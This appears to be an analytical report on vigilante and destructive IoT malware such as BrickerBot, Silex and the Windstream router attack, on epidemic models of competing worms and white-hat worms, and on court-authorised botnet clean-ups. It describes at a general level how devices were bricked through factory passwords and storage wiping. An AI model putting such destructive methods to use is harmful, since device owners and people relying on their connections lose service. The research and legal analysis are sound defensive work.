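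BrickerBot's role is less clear. At the time, Janit0r said only that it had been active on Sierra Tel's network, and he cautioned that other malware had just infected the same modems and might have caused some of the trouble. In December he listed Sierra Tel among his "takedowns" without repeating that caution.

In India, two state-owned providers, BSNL and MTNL, lost large numbers of modems in late July 2017. Janit0r claims a few hundred thousand. The providers' own figures are lower and do not agree:

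- BSNL's chairman gave a figure of nearly 2,000 modems, as domain-b's *BSNL asks internet users to change password after malware attack* (2017) reports.
- BSNL's manager for the state of Karnataka dealt with at least 60,000 there alone, according to a news report that a forum user reposted (brambedkar59, *Malware affects 60,000 BSNL broadband modems in Karnataka*).
- BSNL officials in Hyderabad thought that about 45% of broadband connections had been affected, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malware attacks BSNL broadband services nationwide*.
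- MTNL's chairman put the number of customers affected in Delhi at about 10,000, as The Quint's *Over 10K Consumers Affected by Malware* reports.

The chairman's figure is hard to reconcile with his company's other figures. If the Hyderabad estimate is even roughly right, the true total was well above 70,000, and Janit0r's figure for India may be close.

The symptoms fit BrickerBot only partly. The two chairmen described changed passwords and altered settings, which is milder than ruined storage. Bose reports in *Was It "BrickerBot"?* that some modems also sent users to advertising or pornographic sites, which suggests they carried other malware as well. However, Janit0r sometimes used milder methods, and he claimed responsibility for the Indian attack within days. He says he came forward because he feared that people would blame China, which was in a tense dispute with India.

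Two of Janit0r's other claims conflict with court cases. He says that he disabled video recorders in Washington, D.C., in January 2017 and that investigators mistook this for ransomware. American prosecutors charged two Romanians with putting ransomware on the city police's camera system that month, and one of them pleaded guilty in 2018. Janit0r also claims responsibility for part of the disruption at Deutsche Telekom in November 2016. A German court convicted a British man who had admitted that attack. Several people can attack the same devices in the same week, so the convictions do not prove that Janit0r was lying, but they make his timeline a poor basis for counting, particularly where nobody else has confirmed the cause.

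*BrickerBot*, an assessment by the security company F5's research group, F5 Labs, makes a similar complaint. In August 2017 F5 had noticed a lull in attacks on insecure devices and suggested that BrickerBot or Hajime might be responsible. Janit0r's account would support that idea, but F5 would not accept it without his data. With a dated list of the networks he attacked, researchers could test whether Mirai's probes from those networks fell soon after each attack while probes from similar networks did not.

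### Later destruction: Silex, Windstream and Poland

BrickerBot was easy to copy. In June 2019 Larry Cashdollar, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, found Silex, which logged in to devices with factory passwords, filled their storage with random data, deleted their network settings and halted them. The news site ZDNet counted about 2,000 destroyed devices within hours. The person who claimed to have written Silex said he was 14 and that the project had started as a joke.

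An attack with no known vigilante motive shows the harm of mass destruction most clearly. Between 25 and 27 October 2023, it permanently disabled hundreds of thousands of routers belonging to one American internet provider. Lumen (2024) did not name the provider, but Reuters identified it as Windstream by comparing reports of outages, according to APH Networks' *600,000 routers were bricked in a single cyberattack*.

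Lumen first put the loss at more than 600,000 routers of several makes. In June 2024 it changed this to "hundreds of thousands", mainly ActionTec models, and said the provider may have taken other models offline to limit the damage. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed* reports that scans found 230,000 ActionTec routers on the network before the attack and none three days later. The scans support a figure of roughly 200,000 better than 600,000, although they would have missed any router that did not answer.

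The attackers used Chalubo, a common remote-control program that also infected devices elsewhere without destroying them. Lumen never recovered the part that did the damage, but it is confident that the outage was deliberate because models from one provider failed while the same attackers left other networks alone. It found no link to a known state group. heise online raises other possibilities, including revenge by an employee, blackmail and a failed attempt to take over the routers.

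Lumen could recall only one earlier attack of this type, the AcidRain malware that disabled satellite modems as Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A more recent case also looks like sabotage. On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged controllers, some of which still had factory passwords, at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. Poland's national computer emergency team said the aim was purely destructive, and nobody claimed the damage was meant as protection.

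### Whether destroying devices reduces the number of bots

A destroyed router sends no attack traffic, but the benefit lasts only if the device stays off the internet or comes back in a safer state. Many of the devices in the confirmed cases came back online. In India, some modems became infected again as soon as their owners reconnected them. Loeb (2017) cites a newspaper report that modems remained vulnerable after a reset, even with a new password. Janit0r plausibly explained that changing the password didn't help because BSNL had left the modems' remote-management service open.

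Disabling insecure devices without permanently damaging them is difficult, because any device that its owner can repair with a reset will be vulnerable again.

Janit0r's main evidence of success is a fall in DDoS attacks during 2017. He cites Akamai's reports, which recorded 89% fewer attacks above 100 gigabits per second in the first quarter than a year earlier, and none in the second. But Mirai had already shrunk greatly by February, probably because of the providers' own measures. In April Janit0r said he was not claiming credit for Mirai's weakness in the first quarter, but by December he was using that quarter's figures to justify his work.

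The later figures fit his account less well. Akamai counted 8% more attacks in the third quarter, when he says he disabled hundreds of thousands of modems in India, attacked networks across Latin America and began destroying more than a million cameras and recorders. Attack numbers depend on demand and attackers' choice of methods as well as the supply of bots, so neither the fall nor the rise confirms or refutes his account.

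F5 argues that 10 million devices would be a tiny share of the 8.4 billion connected devices that the research company Gartner forecast for 2017, but most of those were never open to Mirai. Mirai held about 600,000 devices at its peak, so permanently removing 10 million from the pool it could infect should have had a very noticeable effect. Yet Griffioen found Mirai and its variants still spreading widely in early 2018, soon after Janit0r retired. Either he had disabled far fewer devices than he claimed, or replacements, repaired devices and newly discovered flaws had refilled the pool.

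New flaws were part of the problem. In May 2017 the security company Wordfence reported the decline of a router botnet that Janit0r says he had been attacking. The botnet returned a few weeks later with another method of infection. In late 2017 a Mirai variant called Satori spread quickly by exploiting a single new flaw, and Janit0r cites it as proof that the danger remained.

### Owners, manufacturers and providers

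Destroying insecure devices may not lead owners to buy safer ones, because owners may not know why the old ones failed. Geenens expected many to blame a hardware fault. Someone who thinks a camera has worn out may well buy the same model again, and F5 warns that the replacement could be just as insecure. Customers who get their router from an internet provider usually can't choose the replacement model.

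Manufacturers may feel little pressure either. When Sierra Tel tried to order 2,000 more modems, its supplier could offer only 100 at first because so many other providers wanted replacements. The destruction of devices had increased demand for the manufacturer's products. A manufacturer would lose money if it had to replace devices under warranty or if customers switched to a competitor, but customers who don't know about the attack have no reason to claim a replacement or switch. Janit0r says that his attacks on Hikvision and Dahua equipment led many owners to finally install security updates. Those companies' products were in the news, so owners had a better chance of learning what had happened.

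Providers had the strongest reason to act, since thousands of customers phoned them at once. Sierra Tel closed the access route that the malware had used. In India, forum users noticed that Telnet and SSH access had been blocked across the country, which would have kept out criminals as well as BrickerBot. These responses are the best evidence for Janit0r's method, because one change by a provider can protect far more devices than an attacker disables.

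Even so, the pressure often failed. Janit0r complains that several large providers let his attacks continue for months without fixing the problem, and that most blamed faulty updates or network trouble. He praises Sierra Tel for admitting the truth, but notes that it received mainly criticism in response. That criticism gives other providers a reason to stay quiet. Windstream gave its customers little explanation and declined to comment to reporters.

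Customers and providers bear most of the immediate harm. BSNL sent staff to customers' homes, and Sierra Tel's technicians worked around the clock. Windstream replaced the ruined routers, but one subscriber put his losses from the interruption at more than $1,500, according to CircleID's *Mystery Malware Takes Down 600,000 Windstream Routers in Coordinated Attack* (2024). A smaller botnet mostly benefits the targets of DDoS attacks, who are seldom the people whose devices stop working. Chemotherapy is therefore a poor comparison, because a patient agrees to the treatment and hopes to benefit from it.

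### When people depend on the device

Someone who reaches a device's password prompt learns little about what the device is for. Gevers gave the example that disabling an embassy's security camera might look like aggression by another country. Geenens was more worried about medical equipment and the emergency services. He warned that BrickerBot had no control over what it destroyed and could put lives at risk.

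Janit0r's own account supports this criticism. He found that some of the cameras and recorders he was attacking had logins that "strongly implied airports and other important facilities". When British officials warned of a threat to airports and nuclear sites around the same time, he suspected his attacks had prompted the warning. By the time he decided he needed better ways to recognise risky targets, he had been destroying devices for months. He also says a few million mobile-phone users in Venezuela lost service after his attack in August 2017.

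Destroying a router is especially risky because every device behind it also loses its connection. Sierra Tel's customers lost telephone service as well as internet access. Much of the Windstream network served rural areas. Lumen warned that residents there may have been cut off from emergency services, farmers from remote crop monitoring during the harvest, and health workers from patients' records. Lumen inferred these risks from the area and does not report any deaths or injuries.

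An alarm or medical monitor may rely on a router that looks like any other from the internet. An attacker who spares every device that identifies itself as medical equipment could still cut one off by disabling its router. Closing an open port can cause trouble too, but it is less likely to interrupt a phone call than disabling the router. Gevers similarly asked Janit0r to fix the weak point and leave the device working. Fixing it without permission would still be illegal in most places, and many of these devices have no patch to install.

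### F5's criticism and Janit0r's reply

F5 considers the attacks "unquestionably wrong". It argues that good intentions do not justify breaking the law, and that the attacks undermine researchers who study these devices legally. F5 agrees with much of Janit0r's advice to customers and with his view that manufacturers need to make devices harder to attack.

Janit0r, who described himself as "only the messenger", expected people to call him irresponsible and said they would be missing the point. He said he had no hacking background before the project, so a more capable person could have done far worse.

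Silex supports the first part of Janit0r's reply, since a teenager could apparently destroy thousands of devices in an afternoon. But an attack is not justified just because it is easy. Antonakakis and colleagues had shown how weak these devices were by observing existing infections, without disabling any routers. Janit0r's better argument is that botnets of several million devices would have caused more harm than he did. He would need to show that such botnets were likely and that he prevented them, but his evidence is mainly the fall in attacks.

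He also published part of BrickerBot's attack code with his retirement statement. He had disguised the program's structure but left the destructive instructions readable, and he invited other programmers to study them. The code showed readers how many devices were at risk, but it also gave working methods to anyone who wanted to destroy devices.

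## What mathematical models say about competing worms

Securing or destroying vulnerable devices leaves a criminal botnet with fewer to infect. How far the botnet then shrinks depends on how quickly it can replace the infections it loses. Epidemiologists' equations for this also work for malware if "recovery" means a restart that removes the malware but leaves the device as vulnerable as before.

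### Two strains and one pool

The simplest model has two strains of malware, A and B, and each device can carry only one of them at a time. The number of devices infected with strain i, where i is A or B, changes according to

dI_i/dt = b_i·S·I_i/N − g_i·I_i

- N is the number of devices in the vulnerable pool.
- I_i is the number infected with strain i, and dI_i/dt is how fast that number grows per day.
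- S is the number of free devices, so S = N − I_A − I_B.
- b_i is the number of devices that one infected device would infect per day if the whole pool were free.
- g_i is the rate at which infections end, so an infection lasts 1/g_i days on average.

The reproduction number of a strain is R_i = b_i/g_i, and the strain grows only while the free share of the pool, S/N, is greater than 1/R_i. A strain with R = 1.5 needs more than two-thirds of the pool to be free, while one with R = 2 needs more than half. When the free share is between those two values, the strain with R = 2 grows and the other shrinks. The stronger strain keeps growing until the free share falls to half, which is too low for its rival to grow.

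A short calculation shows that this happens from any starting point. Each strain's growth rate per infected device, divided by b_i, is S/N − 1/R_i. Subtracting B's value from A's removes S/N, so ln(I_A)/b_A − ln(I_B)/b_B changes at the constant rate 1/R_B − 1/R_A. If B has the larger R, this rate is negative and the difference falls without limit. Since I_B can't exceed N, I_A must shrink towards zero. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion.

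### A protective worm against a botnet

Suppose the pool has 300,000 devices and A is a criminal botnet with R = 1.5. On its own, A stops growing when 200,000 devices are free, so it settles at 100,000 bots. B, a protective worm with R = 2, would settle at 150,000 on its own.

If someone releases B while A has 100,000 bots, each B infection at first causes 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 new ones. As B spreads, it takes the free devices A needs to replace its losses. Once B reaches 150,000, each A infection causes only 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75 new ones, and A dies out.

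If infections with either strain last 12 hours on average, which is Griffioen's figure for routers, and B starts on ten devices, A is down to its last bot after about 37 days. If B's R were 1.55, reaching that point would take more than ten months.

When B wins, 150,000 devices are infected instead of 100,000, and B's author controls all of them. If the author shuts B down and its hosts become vulnerable again, A returns to 100,000 devices, provided a few of its bots have survived or an operator releases it again. Starting from ten devices, A would pass 90,000 in under 12 days.

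In the long run, each device that the protective worm B holds reduces A by exactly one bot, because A always settles at the size that leaves 200,000 devices free. If B's author capped it at 40,000 devices, about the size of Hajime in early 2018, A would fall from 100,000 bots to 60,000. This drop includes the infections that those 40,000 devices would otherwise have passed on.

An R of 1.5 is also a favorable assumption for the defender. Mirai initially doubled in size about every 75 minutes. If its infections lasted 12 hours at that stage, its R was nearly 8, and a protective worm would have needed to hold about 87% of the pool to stop it. The estimate is rough because the 12-hour figure dates from 2018, but Hajime's tens of thousands of devices were far less than 87% of any pool large enough to contain Mirai.

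### Destroying devices

A destroyed device leaves the pool, and a worm that probes random addresses wastes the probes it sends to that device's address. If an attacker destroys 100,000 of the 300,000 devices, A's R falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × 200,000/300,000 = 1.0, the threshold at which A can no longer sustain itself. Even then, A fades slowly. If the attacker chose the devices at random and infections still lasted 12 hours, A would have about 1,000 bots left after 100 days.

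If owners replace 60,000 of the destroyed devices with equally weak ones, the pool grows back to 260,000. A still needs 200,000 free devices, so it settles at 60,000 bots. The attacker has then destroyed 100,000 devices to remove 40,000 bots. The most important number for judging BrickerBot is therefore how many owners bought equally weak replacements, and neither Janit0r nor his critics had it.

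Permanently fixing 100,000 devices would have the same effect on A as destroying them, but the equations do not include what the owners lose.

Destroying devices works less well against a botnet that doesn't probe at random. An operator who recruits through a residential proxy network, as the recent TV box botnets do, connects to devices that are online and wastes little effort on dead ones. A's R would then stay near 1.5 however many devices someone destroyed, and A would settle at a third of the remaining devices. It would have about 67,000 bots after the loss of 100,000 devices, and about 87,000 after the 60,000 replacements.

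### Winner takes all

In this model every device can infect every other. Prakash, Beutel and colleagues, in *Winner Takes All* (2012), proved a similar result for networks in which each device can infect only the ones it has links to. They assume that

- a device that recovers has no immunity,
- a device carrying one strain cannot catch the other,
- a chain of links connects every device to every other,
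- all devices respond to a given strain in the same way, which they call "fair play".

A strain's strength is then λ·b/g, where b is now the infection rate per link and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which devices are linked. λ measures how well the network's structure supports spreading. If the stronger strain has a strength above 1, it survives and the weaker one dies out, whatever the shape of the network.

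In their proof, when neither strain is growing or shrinking, each strain's pattern of infection across the network must be a positive eigenvector of the same matrix, which is built from the links and from how often each device is free. An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix only scales up or down, and here the scaling factor must equal the strain's g/b. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a matrix of this kind has only one scaling factor for positive eigenvectors, so two strains with different values of g/b can't coexist in a steady state.

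The proof replaces each device's state with a probability of infection, so it leaves out chance. It also shows only that the network returns to the winning strain's steady state after a small disturbance. Prakash and colleagues used simulations to check what happens when the network starts further from that state. They infected 30 devices with each strain and averaged 100 runs on four networks, including a map of 3,995 internet networks and a model of contacts among about 1.6 million people in Portland, Oregon. When the strains had strengths of 6 and 4, the weaker one spread for a while and then disappeared every time. On the smallest network, 1,000 devices all connected to each other, a strain of strength 4 would have kept 750 devices infected on its own.

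Prakash and colleagues also describe when both strains can last. The weaker strain may do better on some devices. The network may consist of two weakly linked groups, which makes the contest very long, or the strains may be nearly equal in strength, which also prolongs it.

This last case probably describes many of Mirai's variants. Griffioen found 39 strain names in six weeks, and the operators had all started from the same code. If the variants had similar reproduction numbers, six weeks was far too short for one to exclude the rest. The pool of vulnerable devices also changed too quickly for that. In November 2016, a single new exploit took only days to change which devices Mirai could enter. The variety of strains in the field therefore doesn't refute competitive exclusion, but the theorem does little to predict which botnets will be around next month.

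### When both strains survive

Exclusion also depends on the first strain locking the second out of a host. In *Interacting viruses in networks* (2012), Beutel, Prakash and colleagues relaxed that assumption by letting a host carry both strains, as a person might use both Firefox and Chrome. They found that below a critical level of competition between the strains, the weaker one also survives.

In the example with 300,000 devices, 150,000 are free and 150,000 carry B once B has settled. A needs the equivalent of 200,000 free devices to survive, so B's hosts must supply the equivalent of the other 50,000. A therefore survives if it can run alongside B and enters B's hosts more than a third as fast as it enters free devices.

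Griffioen found more than one strain on 8.9% of infected devices, so an infection doesn't always lock out rivals. But it is unclear whether lockout fails often enough for a weaker strain to survive, because nobody knows how often rivals tried to get into devices that were already infected.

*Networked Multi-Virus Spread with a Shared Resource* (2020) gives a more general condition for coexistence, based on the *invasion reproduction number*, the number of new infections that one infected device causes when the other strain is already established. The strains can coexist if this number is above 1 for both. In the original example it is 1.33 for B and 0.75 for A, so B can spread where A is established, and A can't return.

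Both invasion numbers can exceed 1 if the strains have different ways of getting in. Suppose that 60,000 of the 300,000 devices have a factory password that only A tries, and that both strains can enter the other 240,000. If B has settled first, A can infect the 150,000 shared devices that are still free and the 60,000 that B can't enter, so A's invasion number is 1.05. If A has settled first, B's is 1.07. The two strains end up sharing the pool, with 40,000 bots for A and 60,000 for B.

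This happens only when A has between 50,000 and 75,000 devices that only it can infect. With fewer, A dies out. With more, it drives out B, even though B spreads faster among the devices both can infect. An operator can therefore gain more from one password its rivals don't use than from a faster scanner, which fits AKUMA's success in Japan.

*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) supports the idea of niches. It describes Mirai's early variants as playing "king of the hill" over many of the same addresses, as Griffioen and Doerr had shown. But it also tracks Hajime and Mozi together for more than eight months, during which both stayed active, and finds that they behave too differently for one to represent the other. Mozi relies heavily on software flaws and Hajime on Telnet passwords, so many devices may be vulnerable to only one of them.

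Much of the mathematical work since Prakash and colleagues concerns strains that spread over different networks of contacts. For malware, the networks could be two proxy services that reach different homes. *May the Best Meme Win!* (2013) shows that strength then predicts the outcome poorly, since a strain on a network with a smaller λ can end up with far more of the population than its rival. Both strains can last when the two networks differ, but not when they are identical, according to the summary in *EpidemIQs* (2025), which uses a published model of this kind to test a simulation system.

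Whether two strains can coexist also depends on how evenly links are spread among devices. According to *Competing Epidemics on Graphs* (2021), the strains cannot coexist if every device has the same number of links in both networks. If a few devices have very many links and most have few, the strains may coexist at almost any combination of infection rates.

A head start can also decide the winner. *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes* (Ye and Johansson, 2021) constructs networks of any size on which either strain can drive out the other, depending on how many devices each has infected at the start. In the simple model, by contrast, the strain with the larger R always wins, even if it arrives late.

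How much of this applies to botnets depends on how they find devices. A bot that probes random addresses can reach any device that accepts connections from the internet, so the simple model, which assumes even mixing, describes Mirai and Hajime reasonably well. It fits the TV box botnets less well, because their operators compete for the same homes if they use the same proxy service but may hardly compete if they use different ones.

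### Worms that take over infected devices

In the models described so far, a worm can't infect a host until the rival's infection ends. In *WORM vs. WORM* (2004), Castaneda, Sezer and Xu proposed a more aggressive method, which turns a malicious worm into an anti-worm that removes the original. They tested it with Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, three worms that had recently spread among Windows computers. The anti-worm keeps part of the original's attack code, so it can reach the same machines.

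In the two-strain model, this plan works only if the copy removes the original. A copy that spreads through the same flaw at the same speed has the same R as the original, so neither strain excludes the other. If the original has 100,000 bots and the copy starts with ten, the ratio stays at ten thousand to one. But if the copy can also enter infected devices and remove the original, the whole pool is available to it. It then grows as fast as it would with no rival, reaches 100,000 bots and eliminates the original.

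A worm that can take over its rival's hosts can end up with more bots even if its R is smaller. Suppose that B's R is only 1.2, below A's 1.5, but B enters A's hosts as easily as free devices and evicts A from them. With the same 12-hour infections, B settles at 50,000 bots and A at 10,000. A then has 90,000 fewer bots than it would without B, or 1.8 fewer for each host B holds, compared with one fewer when B only occupies free devices.

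Whether another strain can take over a device depends on the malware already there. Mirai closes the Telnet port it came in through, so another copy of Mirai could not get in until the device restarts. Some TV box malware, such as xlabs_v1, leaves open the route it used to get in, so another operator can evict it. The assumption that a host belongs to one strain until it restarts is wrong for botnets of this kind.

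### Yamaguchi's simulations

Yamaguchi (2020) simulated both kinds of worm in *White-Hat Worm to Fight Malware and Its Evaluation by Agent-Oriented Petri Nets*. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between states, here "clean" and "infected". The network was a grid of 25 devices, each able to infect only its neighbours.

An earlier simulation that Yamaguchi reports started with Mirai on one device and Hajime on zero to three. Neither worm could take over the other's hosts. With the longest delay before infected devices restarted, Mirai held 92.7% of the devices after 1,000 steps if Hajime was absent. Mirai's share was 46.3% when Hajime started on one device, 30.6% when it started on two and 23.6% when it started on three.

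These are almost exactly a half, a third and a quarter of 92.7%, and Mirai started with those same fractions of the initial infections. The two worms had identical abilities, so on average each one's share of the infected devices stayed about the same as at the start. On the real internet, Mirai already held hundreds of thousands of devices when Hajime started. The percentages are averages over 10,000 runs, so 46.3% could mean that the worms split the grid every time or that Mirai took nearly all of it in half of the runs.

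Yamaguchi then designed a white-hat worm with two new features. It deletes itself after a set lifespan, leaving the device protected until the next restart, and it has some chance of taking over a device infected with Mirai. Each run began with Mirai on 12 devices and the white-hat worm on five. The table shows the average share of devices infected with each after 1,000 steps, when devices restarted after a delay of seven steps.

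| Worm's lifespan | No takeover | 25% takeover | 100% takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Mirai 95.6%, worm 0.0% | Mirai 95.3%, worm 0.0% | Mirai 20.7%, worm 0.0% |
| 3 steps | Mirai 95.5%, worm 0.0% | Mirai 37.3%, worm 25.9% | Mirai 0.0%, worm 38.7% |
| 5 steps | Mirai 90.4%, worm 3.5% | Mirai 0.3%, worm 69.6% | Mirai 0.0%, worm 69.9% |

Without takeover, the worm is almost useless. It deletes itself from a device sooner than Mirai disappears, so it has less time to spread, its R is smaller, and it loses, as the two-strain model predicts. If takeover always succeeds and the worm's lifespan is three or five steps, it eliminates Mirai but then remains on about 39% or 70% of the devices, respectively, even though the lifespan was meant to prevent it from persisting.

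The compromise is better when devices restart less often. With a delay of 11 steps, a lifespan of three and a 100% chance of takeover, Mirai ends up on 0.6% of devices and the worm on 2.9%. But this result depends on fine tuning, since Mirai keeps 32.3% of the devices if the chance of takeover drops to 50%.

Yamaguchi repeated the experiment with 36 devices instead of 25, found similar trends, and concluded that lifespan and takeover matter more than the number of devices. Such a small increase is a weak test of that conclusion. Some of the figures for the larger grid also look like misprints, because at two settings the worm with the one-step lifespan survives on more devices than the one with the three-step lifespan, contrary to every other result.

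Later papers propose ways to manage the worm from outside. Yamaguchi (2020), in *Botnet Defense System and Its Basic Strategy Against Malicious Botnet*, recommends launching only a few worms if they live long or take over infected devices reliably, and otherwise as many as possible. *On Resident Strategy for White-Hat Botnet in Botnet Defense System* proposes keeping a small white-hat botnet in the network permanently to respond when malware returns, with lower and upper limits on its size so that it neither dies out nor fills the network.

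In the example with 300,000 devices, a standing worm that only occupies devices needs at least 100,000 of them to prevent A from growing. If it also takes over A's hosts as fast as A infects free devices, 50,000 are enough, which is still one device in six. Someone also has to count the bots and enforce the limits, which requires keeping the kind of remote control that made Hajime hard to trust. Yamaguchi acknowledges in *Botnet Defense System*, a project page updated in October 2025, that white-hat botnets also use up system resources.

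The two-strain equations leave out that drawback and the load on the network. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* includes the load, comparing defences by the total bandwidth they consume and their peak scanning rate as well as by the number of hosts they protect. By these measures, a worm can beat its rival and still do harm, as Welchia did. In *White Worms Don't Work*, Weaver and Ellis (2006) rejected using worms either to fight other worms or to update computers, both of which people had proposed by then.

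### Asking the owner first

*Ethics in rotten apples* (Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues, 2023) models a worm that stays dormant when it reaches a device and prompts the owner to install an update. If the owner doesn't respond in time, the worm becomes active, spreads to other devices and then installs the update itself. Unlike Yamaguchi's worm, it leaves permanent protection. It exploits the same flaw as the criminal worm and spreads at the same rate.

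When every device could reach every other, the protective worm eliminated the botnet almost completely, whether owners updated quickly or the worm did most of the updating. But if the worm waited for owners who responded slowly, the botnet could briefly hold nearly every device before the updates caught up. Bonacina and colleagues conclude that the worm can't wait long for owners to act.

On a network in which devices had unequal numbers of links, the criminal worm still held more than 20% of devices after the protective worm had died out. This figure is hard to interpret because Bonacina and colleagues set the exponent that controls the inequality to 10, whereas models of networks with highly connected hubs normally use 2 to 3. At 10, hardly any device has many links. Unless the exponent is a misprint, the criminal worm may have persisted in parts of the network that the protective worm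 couldn't reach, and hubs may have contributed little to its survival.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes an update exists and works, while many of the devices Mirai can infect have none. It also assumes that criminal infections never end by themselves, so it leaves out the effect of restarts. Bonacina and colleagues acknowledge that a real update may not fix every vulnerability, and they call for tests against field data.

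### Restarts and reseeding

In the two-strain model, a restarted device returns to a common pool, where any strain may infect it next. In practice, the previous strain has an advantage because its operator can often reinfect the device within hours, probably using the saved password. This works like a longer infection, raising R for botnets that keep good records and making it harder for a latecomer to spread than in the model.

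The lengths of infections don't fit the model either. If infections ended at a constant rate g, half of them would end within about 70% of the average length. For Mozi, with an average of 49 hours, that would be 34 hours, but half of its infections ended within 10.5 hours. Many infections are very short and a few last very long. This affects how fast a botnet grows or dies more than the size at which it levels off, which depends on the average length.

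Reseeding weakens the exclusion result more. In the example where B has R = 2, suppose A's operator installs the malware on 5,000 free devices every day from a loading server. A would otherwise shrink by half its size per day, so it holds steady at 10,000 bots, and B at 140,000. No rival can drive A out while its operator keeps reseeding. Destroying devices also fails to eliminate A. With the pool cut to 200,000 devices and A at its threshold, reseeding 1,000 devices a day maintains a botnet of 10,000. If Griffioen is right that Mirai's variants depended on reseeding, their survival reflects their operators' persistence more than their code.

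The calculation of how many devices stay free is more robust. With or without reseeding, B levels off only when half the pool is free, so A and B together hold 150,000 devices. If police shut down A's loading server, A dies out and B takes over its 10,000 devices, so the total doesn't change. If they shut down B instead, A expands, but with R = 1.5 it can't fill all the space B leaves, and the total falls to about 105,000 while the reseeding continues. On this reasoning, a takedown reduces the number of infected devices only if it removes the strain that spreads best, and then only to the level that the next-best strain can sustain.

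## Who may act on other people's machines

Police may lawfully send a command to someone else's router if a court has given permission. The author of a protective worm who sends the same command, with the same effect, commits a crime unless the owner has agreed, even if the router is safer afterwards.

### Good motives and the criminal law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act, as published on the government site GovInfo, makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending a program or command. It is also a crime to intentionally break into a computer and cause damage recklessly, or even accidentally if the victim suffers a loss.

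BrickerBot's author damaged devices on purpose, so the Act plainly covers him. Hajime is a harder case because the devices kept working. But the Act defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system. In an affidavit included in the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant* (2021), an FBI agent argues that hackers damaged servers by installing web shells, small programs for controlling a server remotely, because the installation impaired the servers' integrity. On this reading, Hajime damaged every router it entered, including those it protected. A judge accepted the argument by signing the warrant, but heard no opposing argument.

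None of these offences requires a wish to do harm, so a good motive matters mainly when a judge sets the sentence. According to the US Congressional Research Service, maximum prison terms range from one year for simple trespass to life for intentional damage that causes a death. Victims can also sue. Anyone who disables routers risks the highest penalties, because people may need those routers to call for help.

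In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to do anything in order to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. A protective worm's author could therefore commit a crime as soon as the worm logs in with a factory password, before it changes anything. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer or to hinder access to its programs or data, and Hajime blocked ports to hinder access. The section also covers people who are reckless about causing these effects.

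Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access to a computer is authorised if someone entitled to control that access agrees to it. An owner can hire a technician to secure a camera, and an internet provider can update routers that it owns or that its contract lets it manage. But owners who never change a factory password have not agreed to let strangers in, and a worm's author who sees only an internet address usually cannot ask them.

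### How a court can authorise a clean-up

The American Act does not apply to otherwise lawful police work, but the police still need legal authority to enter the devices. For botnets, they usually rely on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. It lets a single judge issue a warrant to search computers remotely and to seize or copy their data, if the police are investigating an offence of damaging computers and the damaged computers are in at least five judicial districts. In its application for a warrant against the KV botnet, described below, the Justice Department notes that the rule's drafters had botnets in mind, because investigators would otherwise need warrants from many courts.

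The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying, but not repairing. Prosecutors therefore describe a clean-up as a seizure. In the KV case they argued that the hackers had turned the routers into instruments of crime, so the government could seize them by deleting the malware and disconnecting them from the botnet. They said the owners' innocence made no difference, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision that allowed police to search the property of people who were not suspects.

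Such a warrant requires that a computer already be damaged, so a router with a factory password and no malware doesn't qualify, however likely it is to become infected. Police can use the warrant to end infections, but not to do what Hajime's author did and secure vulnerable devices that criminals have yet to reach.

### Authorised removals since 2021

In January 2021 hackers began breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers through flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. They installed web shells so that they could return. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on 2 March, and many owners cleaned their servers, but the Justice Department says hundreds of web shells remained at the end of the month. An FBI agent expected most of the remaining victims to leave the web shells in place because they were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill to remove them. In April the FBI used each web shell's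 password to copy the shell as evidence and order the server to delete it.

Emotet was malware for Windows computers that spread by email and installed other malware, such as ransomware. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how foreign police took control of its servers in January 2021 and replaced the malware there with their own file. Infected computers downloaded this file as a routine update, which cut them off from the criminals. On 25 April the file uninstalled Emotet. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes Europol, the European police agency, confirming that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) had led the removal.

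The legal basis in Germany was less clear than that provided by an American warrant. Slides by Bertram for the Frankfurt prosecutors' cybercrime office describe a "hybrid" court order for redirecting Emotet's traffic. The order combined elements of a seizure with technical measures and extended to newly discovered systems. Critics questioned whether the BKA had the power to change software on victims' own computers, which is a bigger step than redirecting traffic.

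The KV botnet consisted mainly of old Cisco and NetGear routers. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, used them to hide where its attacks on American infrastructure came from. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the FBI deleted the malware in December 2023 and blocked the routers' communication with the botnet. If any malware remained, the FBI could make it communicate only with itself.

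A Chinese state-sponsored group used PlugX, malware with a built-in command to delete itself, to steal files from Windows computers. After French police gained access to the server that controlled one version of PlugX, the FBI worked with them to send that command to infected computers in the United States. The Justice Department obtained nine successive warrants for this between August 2024 and January 2025.

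In April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, an operation on TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence had broken into. The Russians had changed the routers' settings so that requests for some websites led to fake sites that captured passwords. The FBI restored the proper settings and blocked the intruders' original way in.

| Operation | Devices | Testing beforehand | How an owner can undo it | Way back in for attackers |
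|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of US servers | On an FBI server, with a briefing to an outside expert | Deletion is permanent, but only removed the web shell | Flaws still unpatched |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 1 million computers worldwide | Not mentioned in the US announcement | Deletion is permanent, but only removed Emotet | New infected emails |
| KV botnet, 2023 | Hundreds of US routers | On the affected Cisco and NetGear models | Restart the router | Open again after a restart |
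| PlugX, 2024–2025 | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Of the self-delete command | Deletion is permanent, but only removed PlugX | Infected USB drives |
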